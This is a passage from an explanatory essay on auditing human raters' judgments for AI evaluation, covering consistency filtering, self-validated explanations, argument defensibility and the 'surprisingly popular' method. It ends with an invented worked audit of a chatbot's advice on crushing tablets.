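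The filter also removed mostly lenient raters, since the more consistent half, who were kept, scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on average. This may be partly a result of how consistency was measured, because a rater who gives nearly 100 to everything in a theme varies very little within it. The lenient raters may have been careless, or they may have sincerely thought that fewer of the prompts were dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

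### Standing by a reason

Someone can repeat an answer out of habit, so asking whether they still accept their reason for it is more informative. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, did this with 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could give more than one label, and they explained each in a sentence. At least a month later, they read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names and marked which ones made sense.

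The annotators accepted 89% of their own explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a label an error only if everyone who gave it for that pair has rejected their own explanation. A label therefore stays if one person who gave it still accepts their own explanation, even if the other three annotators disagree. This makes the rule much more likely than a majority vote to keep rare views. Applying the rule cut the number of distinct labels from 878 to 749, and agreement among the annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

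One pair of sentences was about the price of newspaper inserts. In the first, the price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and in the second, it could be as much as $5. One annotator labelled the pair a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation for the label, presumably after seeing that the first sentence gives only a minimum. Two of the other three annotators had accepted the explanation.

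More often the colleagues were stricter. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues required at least two of the other three annotators to accept an explanation, only 642 labels remained and agreement rose to 0.69. Some of that rise came from deleting disagreement. Annotators or their colleagues rejected 153 explanations for the "neither" label, and in 92 of these cases the annotator who wrote the explanation still stood by it. A developer who kept only the explanations that colleagues approved could discard a carer's good reason because the three generalists who judged it had never cared for anyone.

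Asking only the author is risky too, because authors reread their reasons next to everyone else's. A hesitant person may give way to three confident ones, and people who think they are in a minority often write hesitantly. The auditor can reduce this pressure by showing authors their own reasons first and other people's afterwards. Self-validation also lets through people who are consistently wrong, as repeat questioning does.

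The same data can help show whether a question has one right answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) looks at who accepts whose explanations. If people disagree mainly because some items are hard for everyone, it is reasonable to assume one right answer. If the same people keep accepting each other's reasons and rejecting those of others, there are probably several coherent readings. An auditor who found that carers accepted carers' reasons and pharmacists accepted pharmacists' should keep the two groups' judgments separate instead of averaging them. VariErr had too few people to find such patterns, since its four annotators form only six pairs.

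### Answering objections

A reason can also be tested against the objections to it. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues, 2024) does this by recording which arguments attack which others. A set of arguments is defensible if its members don't attack one another and the set has a reply to every attack from outside. The method uses votes only afterwards, to choose a few defensible sets that represent as many people as possible. SSHAC's test of defensible interpretations also ignores popularity.

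One example is an online discussion about electoral reform in Canada. The most common choice, made by 33 people, was to approve only one of the eight arguments, that a party's share of seats should match its share of the vote. This wasn't defensible on its own because it included no reply to the objection that proportional systems leave opinion too divided for anything to get done. Adding the argument that such systems encourage parties to cooperate made it defensible. So a view that fails the test may only be missing a reply, and the auditor should look for one before rejecting the view.

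In the tablet case, somebody might argue that crushing is harmless because everything ends up in the stomach. A pharmacist objects that the coating controls how fast the drug is released. There is no good reply to this, so the argument fails no matter how many people believe it.

The test works for values too. If two people disagree about hiding pills in food and each can answer the other's objections, both positions survive. But someone has to decide what counts as an attack. Bernreiter and colleagues did this by hand, and a moderator who finds an objection decisive could eliminate the view of a minority who don't. The test also favours people who argue well, and a false claim will pass if nobody in the discussion knows enough to challenge it.

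### More popular than people expect

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a method for cases where nobody can look up a fact and the people who know it are outnumbered. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, which need not be the most common one.

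Suppose 100 raters say whether a certain tablet is safe to crush. Seventy say yes, and on average they predict that 10% of the group will say no. The other 30 say no. They know about the coating and also know that most people don't, so they predict that only 20% will say no. The average prediction is

$$0.70\times10\%+0.30\times20\%=13\%$$

Since 30% actually said no, "no" is surprisingly popular and the method picks it, although it lost the vote by 70 to 30.

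The method depends on the informed minority knowing that it is a minority. If the 30 were pharmacists who thought everyone knew about coatings, they might predict that 80% would say no. The average prediction would then be 31%, just above the actual 30%, and the method would pick the dangerous answer. It also does badly when the minority is very small. If only two raters in 100 say no and the average prediction is 5%, "no" is less popular than expected, so the method rejects it even if the two are right.

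The method can also favour a false answer. The 30 might have believed a false rumour about the tablet and known that most people hadn't heard it. Their answers and predictions would then look exactly like those of informed raters. An auditor should therefore treat a surprisingly popular answer as a good reason to investigate, not as proof.

For values, the result shows only that people underestimate how common an opinion is. If 30% of people think it wrong to hide pills in food and the average prediction is 13%, that gap is worth knowing about, but it doesn't make the opinion more likely to be right.

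### An audit from start to finish

In an invented example, a pool of 120 generalists, 60 doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and 20 family carers rates a chatbot's advice on giving medicines at home. Each person gives one reason for or against crushing a parent's tablets. The auditor sorts the 200 answers into 40 distinct reasons, 18 of which occur only once, so the chance that the next answer will give a new reason is about 9% (18/200).

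The auditor then works out where the 18 came from.

| Group | People | Reasons that nobody else in the pool gave | Chance that the group's next answer is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Clinicians | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Family carers | 20 | 9 | 45% |

Another carer is about nine times as likely to add a new reason as another generalist or clinician. The figure for carers is rough because it comes from only 20 people, but the difference is large enough to act on. The auditor also asks everyone in the pool who else is affected by the chatbot's advice, and several mention night staff in care homes, who weren't in the sampling frame. The developer recruits 30 more carers and 10 night staff, and they contribute 12 new reasons.

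The auditor now has 52 reasons to test. A month later, the auditor shows the people who gave them their own reasons, then everybody's, without names. Three of the 52 are no longer supported by anyone who gave them. Pharmacists check the factual claims and find that four are false. The auditor collects objections to the views about values and asks their holders to reply, and all of these views survive. Five of the 12 new reasons are examples of the audit's different outcomes.

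| New reason | Who gave it | What the tests found | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust from some crushed tablets can harm a pregnant carer's baby | Two carers | The product information confirms it | Adds the warning to the marking criteria |
| A tablet with a line across it is always safe to crush | Three carers | All three stand by it, but some slow-release tablets have such a line | Rejects it, and tests whether the chatbot corrects people who believe it |
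| Hiding tablets in a parent's food is deceitful, even for the parent's own good | Two carers | It survives the objections, as does the opposite view | Keeps both as defensible positions |
| Most people who ask have already crushed a tablet | One night worker | No reference book has the answer, and one supporter is too few for the "surprisingly popular" method | Keeps it for now and surveys users |
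| Crushed tablets work better at breakfast | One carer | The carer no longer stands by it | Drops it |

The warning about dust goes into the criteria although only two people in 240 gave it.

Of the pool's original 40 reasons, 36 survived, as did 9 of the 12 new ones, so the reference set has 45 views. The original pool's coverage was 36 out of 45, or 80%, and its validity was 36 out of 40, or 90%. The true coverage is probably lower, since the reference set is also missing any justified view that nobody has mentioned yet.

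The developer has room for eight positions on values in the chatbot's guidelines and wants justified representation among the 240 people. The guarantee applies to groups of at least 30. When the auditor shows everyone the view that hiding tablets is deceitful, 26 people approve it, all of them carers, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The developer could let the 50 carers choose two of the eight positions. The guarantee would then apply to groups of at least 25 carers, so it would cover the 26. The audit can't determine whether carers should have those two places, because that is a question about stakes.

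Finally, the auditor repeats the Good-Turing estimate on the larger pool. Suppose 8 of the 50 carers' answers are now reasons that nobody else has given. The chance that the next carer will add something new has fallen from 45% to 16%. That is still about three times the original figure for generalists and clinicians, so the auditor recruits more carers next.
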